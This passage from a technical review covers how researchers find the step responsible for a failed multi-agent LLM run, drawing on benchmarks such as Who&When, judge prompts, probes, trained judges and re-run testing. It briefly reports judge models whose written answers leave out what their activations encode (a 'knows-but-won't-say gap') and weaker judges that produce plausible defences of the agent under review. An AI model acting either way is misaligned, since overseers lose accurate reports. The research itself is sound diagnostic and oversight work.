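Replacing a step with an ideal action can also put the blame on a step that contained no mistake. Suppose an orchestrator starts the run with the instruction "Pay this invoice". An oracle that knows what will go wrong could replace this with "Pay this invoice, which is in euros", and the failure would then be traced to the original instruction. *ReCast* therefore allows only "feasible" corrections, the judge model in *DeFA* considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point, and *Error-Propagation Modeling*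 allows only minimal repairs. These limits rule out the worst cases, but deciding what was feasible or minimal still takes judgment.

### The last chance to recover

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment when the run could no longer be saved. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs. Let Tₜ be the first t steps of a run, C(Tₜ) the set of all feasible ways to continue from there, and Ω the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The decisive step is

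t* = min { t : Ω(Tₜ followed by T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(Tₜ) }

The decisive error is the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. When the reader dropped the currency, the converter could still have asked for it. The converter guessed instead, but the checker could still have rejected the order. Once the checker approved it, the payment tool was bound to send $12,000, so the checker's approval was the decisive error.

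Chen and colleagues connect the formula to the agents' roles. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the run was recoverable until then. This approach is useful for testing safeguards, and it resembles how an organisation holds an inspector accountable for what passes inspection. Its weakness is the opposite of the earliest rule's. The reader could drop the currency from every invoice and never be held responsible, as long as a checker with access to the invoice came later.

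Failure is rarely strictly inevitable while a model might still do something sensible later in the run. Suppose the converter asks about nine in ten missing currencies, and the checker rejects half of all wrong orders. After the reader's omission, the chance of failure is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After the converter's guess it is 0.5, and after the checker's approval it is 1. It reaches 1 only because the payment tool is ordinary software. If a model sent the payments and queried one suspicious order in a thousand, failure would not be inevitable until the money had left. The strict rule therefore tends to place the decisive step late in the run. A looser rule, such as choosing the first step after which failure is at least as likely as success, would select the converter's guess.

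A trace also shows only one continuation, so annotators have to imagine the others. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, avoids this by calling an error unrecoverable if the trace shows no recovery from it, without claiming that recovery was impossible. *AgentRx* (2026) similarly looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* assigns no responsibility to an error that a later step corrected. In the invoice case nobody corrected the reader's omission, so these rules lead back to the reader. A rule that required recovery to have been impossible would instead select the model at the other end of the chain.

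The formula also mishandles tasks that could not have succeeded from the start. Because the payment limit was outdated, the supplier would have been underpaid whatever the reader wrote. The earliest step after which every continuation fails is therefore step 1, so the reader would be held responsible even if its reading were perfect. Requiring that success was still possible just before the decisive step would fix this.

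The formula and the principle about roles can also give different answers. Without a checker, the converter has the last chance to recover, so the formula selects the converter. But if nobody made the converter responsible for missing currencies, the principle gives no reason to excuse the reader.

### When no single repair is enough

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for runs with several errors where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the failure. The decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Suppose the invoice workflow has no checker, and a separate agent omits a delivery charge of $300. The right payment is now $13,500, but the supplier receives $12,000. Correcting only the currency leaves the supplier $300 short, while adding only the charge leaves it $1,200 short, so the currency error is decisive. This rule helps a team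 with several faults decide which to repair first.

Most failed runs end in text, which is harder to measure than a shortfall in dollars. Wang and colleagues correct the first i steps of a trace, use a language model to simulate the outcome, and compare that outcome with the right answer. The comparison uses an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, and S(i) is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction. The score of step i is

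ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

This is the gain from correcting step i when all the earlier steps are already correct. It can differ from the gain in the definition, which comes from correcting step i alone. In the workflow with two readers, where the currency counts only if both report it, correcting either reader alone gains nothing. The second reader still receives the whole gain in the score, because the first reader is already correct when the second is corrected.

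One of their cases is a puzzle in the programming language Unlambda, in which the agents had to find a missing character. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9 without checking them, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution. The final answer was "k" instead of a backtick. Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not enough, and they select step 12. Step 12 is a plausible choice, since the assistant could have admitted that it lacked information. But a one-character answer is either right or wrong, so it is unclear what it means for a correction to help but not enough.

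The table shows how the four rules apply to three versions of the invoice workflow. The entries for Zhang and colleagues are based on a literal reading of the adjustment of later actions. The entries for Wang and colleagues are based on their score and the assumption that later steps respond to earlier corrections.

| Rule | Original workflow | Outdated payment limit | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
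| Zhang and colleagues: earliest successful correction | Reader | Reader | First reader |
| Chen and colleagues: failure becomes inevitable | Checker | Reader | First reader |
| Xia and colleagues: same agents run on | Reader | No step | No step |
| Wang and colleagues: largest gain | Reader | Payment tool | Second reader |

The score selects the payment tool because the tool's limit is the last obstacle to a correct payment, even though that limit had no effect in the actual run.

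### What the Who&When annotators did

Failure attribution methods are usually scored against labels from human experts, so the rule those experts apply in practice matters more than the formula. Three experts labeled the runs in Who&When, spending about 84 hours in total (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2), or some 27 minutes per run. They divided the runs among themselves. For each run, an expert chose an agent and a step, gave a reason, and marked the label if unsure of it. The uncertain share ranged from 15% to 30%. The three then discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, and checked some of one another's work.

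Their written guideline differs from the formula. Under the guideline, annotators pick the agent that made "the most serious mistake" and then that agent's first mistake, with "some subjectivity" allowed. They must choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. In the invoice case, the formula selects the reader agent, but an annotator might reasonably consider the checker's mistake the most serious, because the checker had the invoice and the euro sign in front of it. A method that applied the published definition perfectly could therefore still disagree with the labels.

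Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined the labels of 29 Who&When runs and judged 14 of them uncertain. All 29 runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code, and the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The researchers found three reasons for the uncertainty, and some runs had more than one:

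- In nine runs, the system made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error.
- In five, responsibility was split between an agent that gave a poor instruction and one that handled it badly.
- In seven, the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

One run shows the first two problems together. The system had to find an entry in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. It first scrolled through the archive, then tried a calendar, and later tried to guess the page's address from the pattern of other addresses. The Who&When label is step 32, where the browsing agent failed to scroll to the bottom as instructed. But during the second attempt, the orchestrator told the agent to click on a year that the calendar did not offer, and the agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Choosing step 32 treats everything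 after the first attempt as irrelevant, although the later attempts could have succeeded.

The uncertain labels also affect the scores of judge models. GPT-4o picked the labelled step in 44% of the clear cases and 24% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-5 picked it in 53% and 7%. The gap probably overstates the effect of bad labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues looked for uncertainty after comparing the models' answers with the labels, which may have drawn their attention to runs where the two differed. Also, in five of the 15 clear cases, a content filter had blocked a call to the model at the labelled step, which is easier to locate than a faulty judgment.

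### How often independent annotators agree

Several groups have measured agreement between people who labelled the same runs separately, using Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for more, and Krippendorff's alpha for any number. For all three, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In a run with dozens of steps, two people rarely pick the same one by chance, so a kappa of 0.73 means they chose different steps in roughly a quarter of the runs.

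*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers the first mistake in a run, whether or not it caused a failure. *TrajAudit* (2026) and *CodeTracer* (2026) study coding agents. The *CodeTracer* annotators start from a failing test and work backwards until the preceding steps contain no error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes runs on the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench and a group of longer runs with more code.

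| Source | Step to find | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG*, τ²-Bench runs | Critical error | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 |
| *TrajAudit* | Earliest decisive error | Cohen's kappa 0.78 |
| *CodeTracer* | Error-critical step | Cohen's kappa 0.73 |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | First mistake | Cohen's kappa 0.73 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, longer runs | Critical error | Fleiss' kappa 0.674 |
| Chen and colleagues | Point where failure is inevitable | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 |

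The two *TRAJDEBUG* figures are probably too high. Models had proposed a critical step before the annotators began, which could have steered them towards the same answer. The 0.674 figure also excludes runs on which no two of the three annotators agreed. Chen and colleagues found higher agreement on the responsible agent (alpha of 0.72) than on the step, as expected when one agent may act many times in a run.

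Annotators can agree closely on a label that is causally wrong, because they can share a mistaken idea of what would have happened if the step had been correct. *TrajAudit* tested labels by correcting the chosen step and resuming the run. It notes that a successful run is evidence that the step was on a causal path to the failure, but does not prove that it was the only cause.

### Several answers at once

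*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed run often has no single correct label for the decisive error. Agents can usually reach a goal in several ways, so whether a step looks wrong depends on the approach the analyst has in mind. In the paper's example, an analyst who expects the agents to start by searching the web blames a different step from one who accepts starting with code.

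The MP-Bench benchmark keeps the annotators' separate answers. Of its 289 runs, 169 come from Magentic-One and average 33 steps, and 120 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average eight. Three experts read every run, which took about 346 hours in total. For each step, they recorded whether it was wrong and, if so, why and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

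These figures show that experts often disagree about what counts as a mistake, and every definition of a decisive error depends on that. They don't measure disagreement about the decisive error itself, because the guideline told the experts to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same mistake. Two experts could agree on what made a run fail and still produce different lists because one was more thorough about minor slips.

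In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who flagged them and score a model by how well it reproduces the ranking. The measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Each step in the model's list earns a gain that rises with its number of human votes, divided by log₂(position + 1), so a step counts for less the lower it appears. The total is then divided by the total for the ideal order. Suppose step A has three votes and step B has one, and the gain equals the number of votes. A model that lists B first scores

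(1/1 + 3/1.58) / (3/1 + 1/1.58) ≈ 0.80

The model gets substantial credit for the wrong order, whereas a benchmark with one label would have marked its first choice as simply wrong.

The researchers ran each model three times on every trace and ranked the steps by how many of the model's answers included them. One version of the measure considers the top five steps and gives extra weight to those with the most votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on this version, scoring 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random choice. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to about 0.50 and 0.82. A judge model compared the systems' explanations with the experts' and gave the best of them about 8 out of 10.

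In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at finding the responsible step mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that experts disagree. The researchers changed both the annotators' task and the measure, and a score that gives partial credit for a ranked list is not comparable with the share of exact matches. They also point out that repeated answers from one model vary much as the experts' answers do, but some of that variation could be noise. On the Magentic-One runs, every model's score rose when the researchers combined ten answers instead of three, as you would expect if averaging removed random mistakes.

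### How much disagreement better definitions would remove

The opposite view is that much of the disagreement comes from vague instructions and incomplete records. Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not the full inputs they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the runs in Who&When, a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step from the outputs alone. For one of these runs, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

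Some labels appear to disagree only because they were made to answer different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels the origin of a failure, which is the earliest deviation that led to it, and compares this with the decisive step in 88 Who&When runs. An origin at or before the decisive step is compatible with the Who&When label, so only a later origin counts as a real disagreement.

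A direct test would give the same annotators the same runs twice, once with only the outputs and a loose guideline and once with full traces and an exact rule. None of these groups did that. The closest evidence is from TraceElephant, whose annotators had full traces and a formal definition and reached an alpha of 0.64. This suggests that annotators still disagree a good deal even with full traces and a formal definition, although this definition required them to judge what might still have happened, which is unusually difficult.

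The uncertain runs in *DoVer* suggest which disagreements are easiest to remove. If a system made several attempts, annotators can label each attempt separately, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues propose. If an instruction was bad and the agent receiving it failed to object, a written statement of each agent's duties may settle who should have noticed. Labels with no visible error behind them may be mistakes. A definition seems less likely to settle a dispute over which of two reasonable strategies the agents should have followed. *Locating Hidden Failures* also describes some runs that fail without any single decisive mistake, and excludes them from its analysis of first mistakes.

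Whatever rule annotators use to choose the decisive error, their label is more useful if they also state the rule and list the other steps whose correction would have prevented the failure.

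## Finding the responsible step by reading the record

The least demanding way to look for a decisive error is to give a judge model the trace of a failed run and ask which step was responsible. This needs no second run and no access to the original workflow. Most researchers test the approach on Who&When, the benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, and report two measures. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact labelled step.

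The 184 failed runs in Who&When come from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent automatically assembled 126 of these systems as teams of agents for particular tasks, and each team contributes one run. These runs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One. They average about 52 steps by Wang and colleagues' count, and the longest has 130.

### Three ways to present a trace

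Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three procedures. In "all at once", the judge receives the task and the whole trace in a single prompt and answers with an agent, a step and a reason. In "step by step", it receives the task and only the first step, and predicts whether that step contains the decisive mistake. After each "no", it also receives the next step and answers again, until it answers "yes". In "binary search", it receives the whole trace and predicts which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half and predicts again, until one step remains, so a run of 128 steps takes seven questions.

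In the invoice case, a judge that received the whole record at once could compare the reader's omission with the checker's approval. A judge that went step by step would start with "12,000". If it flagged the missing currency, it would stop before reaching the checker. A judge using binary search would first choose whether the error was in the first two components or the last two.

In the 2025 tests, the best procedure for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the responsible step was right 14.2% of the time. Random choice would find the right step in 19.1% of the short runs and 4.2% of the long ones, or between 12% and 14% overall, depending on how the two groups are weighted. The best procedure for naming steps was therefore barely better than guessing, if at all. Accuracy also fell as traces got longer. Wang and colleagues put it at around 15%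 for traces of ten steps and almost zero for traces approaching 100.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* gives separate figures for the two groups, for judges that also had the correct answer to the task:

| Procedure | Agent accuracy, short runs | Agent accuracy, long runs | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
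| All at once | 61.1% | 50.0% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 39.7% | 36.0% | 27.4% | 6.6% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole trace helps the judge name the responsible agent, while reading smaller pieces helps it name the step. This is partly because naming an agent requires less precision. An agent in Magentic-One may act dozens of times, so a judge that is three steps off can still name the right agent. The judge also needs the whole trace to compare what each agent did. To name a step, it has to find one passage and report its exact position, which is easier in a shorter text. But a judge that goes step by step has to decide before it sees what a mistake led to, so it may stop at an early slip that did no harm and blame the wrong agent.

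Checking the record step by step also uses more tokens than checking it all at once, because every question repeats the earlier steps. On long runs, it took about 88,000 tokens per run, compared with 22,000 for checking all at once.

Giving the judge the correct answer does not always help it find the source of a failure. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder named the right agent in 51.7% of the long runs when it had the answer and 60.4% when it did not. The difference is only five runs, but other models also did better without the answer. The answer shows that the run went wrong, which the prompt already states, but gives little indication of where.

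### Better prompts and newer models

Part of the early weakness came from the prompts. In the *DoVer* study, Ma and colleagues made two small changes to the all-at-once prompt: they numbered the steps in the trace and added a short reminder of the guidance that the human annotators had followed. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs rose from 6% to 24%, or from three or four runs to 14 of the 58. Without the numbers, a judge that had found the right passage still had to count the steps to give the right answer. The reminder matters when several steps contain mistakes, because it specifies which of them the annotators were asked to label.

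Newer models brought a larger improvement. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models, apparently with the step-by-step procedure:

| Judge model | Agent accuracy, short runs | Agent accuracy, long runs | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 57.1% | 50.8% | 25.0% |
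| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |

These scores rest on few runs. The short-run figures are all multiples of 1/63 and the long-run figures are all multiples of 1/28, so the test evidently covered 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. Each long run counts for 3.6 percentage points, so the best and worst models on long runs are only four runs apart, and a score of 35.7% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 21% to 54%. This is too little data to rank the models, but all five are well above chance, unlike GPT-4o with the original prompts.

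Other recent models do worse. *ReCast* tested GPT-5.6 Luna step by step on nearly all of Who&When and found a step accuracy of 32.0% on short runs and 19.0% on long ones. Even the best judges miss the labelled step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. Some of these misses come from uncertain labels, so judges probably can't reach a perfect score.

### Reading the judge's activations

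Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether a judge's answer uses everything the judge has computed about the trace. This requires access to a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, so they used seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters as judges. Each model read finished Who&When traces. The experiment therefore examines how a judge processes the record of another system's mistake, but doesn't examine the activations of the model that made the mistake.

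The researchers took the judge's activations at the last token of each step and trained a linear probe on them. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a list of numbers x into one score,

s(x) = w · x + b

where training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the labelled steps score high and the others score low. On a new trace, the probe picks the step with the highest score. Its step accuracy was between 36.5% and 47.6% on short runs, depending on the model. The best of three prompts got between 11.1% and 23.8% from the same models. On long runs the probes scored 17.9% to 28.6% and the best prompts 3.6% to 17.9%.

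The difference suggests that the activations contain usable information about the labelled step that the written answer does not reflect. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap", which may be too generous. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labelled examples, so they could pick up patterns in the benchmark, such as the kinds of step that annotators tend to blame. The researchers also trained a separate probe at two points in every layer of each model, and choosing the best of dozens on so few runs could raise the score by luck.

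To bring that information into the answer, they connected two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token. "Locator" heads are those whose attention, at the moment the judge answers, most often falls on the labelled step. "Writer" heads are those that contribute most to the step number the judge gives. The procedure, called grafting, has the locator heads vote for a step and then pushes the writer heads towards that step's number:

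z′ = z + β · (‖Z‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here z is a writer head's output, v is the direction that most favours the chosen number over the alternatives, and β sets the strength of the push. The fraction scales v to the size of Z, the combined output of all the heads in the layer. The researchers needed labels to find the locator heads, but a grafted judge can read a new trace without them.

Grafting beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and run length. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, went from 10.7% to 28.6% on long runs. The locator heads' vote determines the push, so one could also skip the graft and read the vote directly, and it would be useful to compare the two methods. The gain is of limited use to engineers for now, because the best grafted model reached 38.1% on short runs, and all five commercial models scored higher from a prompt alone.

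### Rebuilding the dependencies before judging

A trace lists steps in the order they happened but doesn't show which earlier steps each one used. Step 16 may depend on step 3 and have nothing to do with step 15. Several methods therefore have a model reconstruct the dependencies as a graph and then search the graph for the error.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* presents one such method, CHIEF. It divides the run into subtasks, using two solved examples of similar tasks as a guide, and checks the division against the trace. For each agent in each subtask, it summarises what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links subtasks, agents and steps wherever one passed something to another. Next, it describes what success would have meant for each subtask, including the evidence the agents should have checked. Finally, it works backwards from the last subtask, comparing the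 results with these descriptions and narrowing the search from subtasks to agents to steps.

This leaves a list of candidate steps, which CHIEF narrows with a few rules. If a step received good input and produced bad output, CHIEF identifies that step as the cause. If the input was already bad, CHIEF follows the data back to the first step that turned good input into bad output. In a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the orchestrator if it keeps sending the same command despite repeated error messages, and to the other agent if the orchestrator keeps trying sensible new approaches and that agent keeps failing.

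In the invoice case, the graph would link the invoice to both the reader and the checker. This would show that the checker also had access to the euro sign, which is easy to overlook in a plain list of steps. The rule about data would still trace the error to the reader.

CHIEF's step accuracy without the correct answer was 45.6% on short runs and 29.3% on long ones. The graph alone does not explain these results. On long runs, a judge given the graph without the search and the rules had higher step accuracy than a plain prompt (19.0% versus 5.2%) but lower agent accuracy (37.9% versus 50.0%). Adding a dense graph to a long trace gives the judge even more to read. The language model that builds the graph may also invent a link, which later stages then use as if it were real.

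*Error-Propagation Modeling* starts at the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer. It collects every earlier step whose output fed into that one, then goes through them in order, marking where an error entered and which steps passed it on, changed it or corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Each search produces at most two candidates, and a model then estimates which repair would have prevented the failure.

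Using GPT-4o, this method reached a step accuracy of 50.0% on short runs and 32.8% on long ones. Both halves of the method contribute to its accuracy. Without the search for loops, accuracy on short runs dropped to 33.3%, so many of the failures in short runs probably involve agents repeating the same steps. On long runs, the method beat CHIEF by 3.45 points, or two runs out of 58. Oddly, GPT-4o, an old model, did better here than three newer open models, the best of which reached 40.5% on short runs. The method's prompts and its fixed rules for assigning responsibility may suit GPT-4o and this benchmark better than other models or workflows.

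Wang and colleagues are stricter about links. Their method, *DCFA*, accepts a link from one step to a later one only if a model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. In the invoice case, the model could reject the link between the reader's omission and the converter's wrong figure, because the error also required the converter's own guess. DCFA forms a first guess from the graph, then moves forwards and backwards along the links, keeping steps whose simulated correction brings the result closer to the right answer. The method has to be given that answer in advance.

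Across six judge models, the method averaged 44.8% accuracy on short runs and 20.7% on long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best of the other methods tested. The simulated corrections raised overall accuracy only from 30.1% to 32.7%, while increasing the running time from 32 to 300 seconds per trace.

### Judges trained for the task

Another approach is to train a model specifically to find the responsible step. Having experts label enough runs is expensive, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues generated more than 2,000 labelled traces automatically. For a failed run, a model that had the correct answer proposed a small correction at each step in turn, and the researchers simulated the rest of the run. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive error. For a successful run, they corrupted one step and, if the run then failed, labelled that step as the cause.

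They used these traces to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent. The other half depended on the distance between the predicted step t̂ and the labelled step t*:

r = exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2)

An exact match scores 1, a miss by one step scores 0.61, and a miss by two scores 0.14. This lets the model learn from near misses, even though the benchmark itself gives them no credit.

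When the small model wasn't given the correct answer, training raised its step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on short runs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, did about as well, scoring 38.8% and 19.0%.

A superficial reading of the record can miss the step that caused a failure. In one of their cases, a workflow had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in a company's early 2024 figures, and it wrongly answered "North". The untrained version of the small model attributed the failure to a code execution error at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4 also picked step 6 but noted a possible deeper cause. AgenTracer-8B identified step 2, where a web-browsing agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date. The mistake became apparent only from evidence at step 11.

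The researchers also tested whether the diagnoses were useful, a test that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. They gave AgenTracer-8B's explanations to failing systems and let them try again for up to three rounds. The systems' performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. Feedback from GPT-4.1, produced with an established self-criticism method called CRITIC, made one system worse, by 5.5% in the third round.

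*ReCast* trains a judge on activations instead of text. A model with fixed weights processes the trace, and a much smaller network learns to score the steps from that model's activations. The small network also receives the difference between each step and the average step of successful runs. Raw activations from the last layer separate the responsible step from the others only weakly, so the method depends largely on choosing the right layers and training on them. The judge scored 45.4% on short runs and 33.3% on long ones.

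| Method | Model | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Prompt only (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| CHIEF, as first reported (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, as rerun by *ReCast* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| *Error-Propagation Modeling* | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
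| DCFA (Wang and colleagues) | Average of six | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| AgenTracer-8B (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Trained Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| *ReCast* | Qwen3.5-27B with a trained network | 45.4% | 33.3% |

A strong model with a plain prompt does about as well as the most elaborate methods do with older or smaller models, though it was tested on only half the runs. The graphs and the training may make up for weaknesses that newer judges no longer have. They might also improve a newer judge, but none of these papers tested a graph method with a model like Claude Opus 5. The two rows for CHIEF show that a method's score can drop by five points or more when another group runs it with a different model.

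Scores also depend heavily on where the failures come from. *Who&When Pro* (2026) is a successor benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error, so the labels do not depend on anyone's reading of a trace. *ReCast* reached 91.4% on the benchmark's text runs after training on other runs from the same source. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.6% without such training, at least twice its accuracy on Who&When. Cleaner labels could account for some of the difference. But an injected error probably also stands out more than a natural one, which was a plausible output for the model that made it, so a company should not expect 91% on its own failures.

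### When the task itself is faulty

Sometimes no agent is to blame for a failure. A coding agent can fail a test because its code is wrong, but also because the instructions were ambiguous, the test gives inconsistent results, or the test environment is broken. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang built AutoTriage to tell these causes apart. This matters for training as well as for repairs, because penalizing a model for failing a faulty test can train it to avoid correct code.

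In its fullest version, AutoTriage's judge works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where it can execute code, run the tests and look through error logs. Hu and colleagues compared three models, each with text only, with read-only access to the files, and with the full sandbox. The best combination was GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, which agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between the humans themselves. Not every model benefited from being able to run code.

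These figures are much higher than the step accuracies on Who&When, but the task is easier because the judge chooses among a few kinds of cause instead of picking one step out of fifty. Software tests also give the judge something definite to check, which a question about web pages usually doesn't.

The weaker judges consistently erred towards blaming the task, and produced plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the cause. An engineer who relied on such a judge would spend time repairing sound tests and leave the agent's faults unfixed.

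### An untested hypothesis

Ma and colleagues object that an attribution based only on a log remains an "untested hypothesis". A judge that reads the trace only predicts what correcting the named step would have changed, without making the correction. The objection also applies to the graph methods, although they are described in terms of counterfactuals and verification. In *Error-Propagation Modeling*, for instance, the final "counterfactual verification" is a model's opinion about an untested repair.

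The Who&When benchmark has the same limitation because its annotators also worked by reading the record. A high score therefore means that a judge agrees with human readers. If both find the same wrong explanation plausible, the judge's answer is scored as correct. Only rerunning the workflow with the suspected step corrected can show whether the correction would have helped.

Doing that for every failure is often too expensive, and it may not be necessary for an engineer who only wants to know which component to repair. Counts over many runs can show what usually goes wrong even if many of the individual attributions are mistaken. Suppose an invoice workflow has failed 100 times, and the reader caused 60 of the failures, the converter 30 and the checker 10. A judge names the right component 70% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two. On average, it will attribute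 48 failures to the reader, 31.5 to the converter and 20.5 to the checker. These differences are smaller than the true ones, but the reader still has the most failures.

The argument fails if the mistakes are biased in one direction, as they were with the weaker judges in AutoTriage. Suppose a second judge correctly attributes every error by the converter and the checker, but attributes 40% of the reader's errors to the converter because the wrong dollar amount first appears there. Its totals will be 36 failures for the reader, 54 for the converter and 10 for the checker. This judge is right 76% of the time, more often than the first, but its totals would lead the engineer to fix the converter first, when the reader caused the most failures.

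The engineer can guard against this by finding the true cause of each failure in a random sample and comparing the results with the judge's. If the sample shows that the judge identifies only 60% of the failures caused by the reader and never attributes other failures to it, then the 36 failures the judge attributed to the reader imply that the reader caused about 36 / 0.6 = 60.

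## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the workflow

To test whether a particular step caused a failure, an engineer restores the workflow's state just before that step, replaces the step's output with a corrected one, re-runs the later steps, and compares the result with the original failure. In the invoice case, the engineer would change the reader's output from "12,000" to "12,000 euros" and re-run the converter and the checker. If the workflow now orders a payment of $13,200, the reader's omission may well have caused the underpayment.

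Nushi and colleagues did much the same with their captioning system in 2017, with crowdworkers supplying the corrections. Language-model workflows are harder to test because their outputs vary from run to run and their tools act on the outside world.

### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

In *DoVer*, Ma and colleagues automate the test in four stages:

1. A language model divides the trace into attempts. An attempt starts when the system makes or revises its plan and ends at the next revision.
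2. For each attempt, a model reads the record and names a suspected agent and step, with a reason.
3. A model turns this diagnosis into an edit, which changes either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent.
4. The system restores the saved state at that step, applies the edit and runs on to the end. It does this three times.

DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages. If a browsing agent misreads a page, DoVer can give it a clearer instruction but can't correct the reading. Limiting edits to the orchestrator's messages makes the method easier to transfer between systems. Adding it to a second framework took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

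The published Who&When logs lacked the information needed to restart the runs, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again with GPT-4o and worked on the new failures. The tasks come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of web-research questions. The researchers also added 45 questions from Level 1, GAIA's easiest level, and 2,400 maths problems from GSMPlus. A different team of agents solved the maths problems.

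| Tasks | Failed on the first run | Attempts edited | Re-runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 26 of 28 | 72 | 17.6% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 26 of 29 | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA Level 1 | 26 of 45 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 214 of 2,400 | 198 | 49.0% |

DoVer also classifies each diagnosis, counting it as validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. If fewer succeed, the result depends on whether the agents followed the edited instruction and how much closer they came to the answer, measured against up to five milestones from a human solution. If they followed it in at least two re-runs and gained more than 20%, or about one milestone, the diagnosis is partially validated. If they followed it without gaining that much, the diagnosis is refuted, and in all other cases it is inconclusive.

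| Tasks | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA Level 1 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

One refuted diagnosis concerned a question about the arrival time of a busy commuter train. The diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. The edit added an instruction to open the file, and the re-runs still failed even though the agent followed it.

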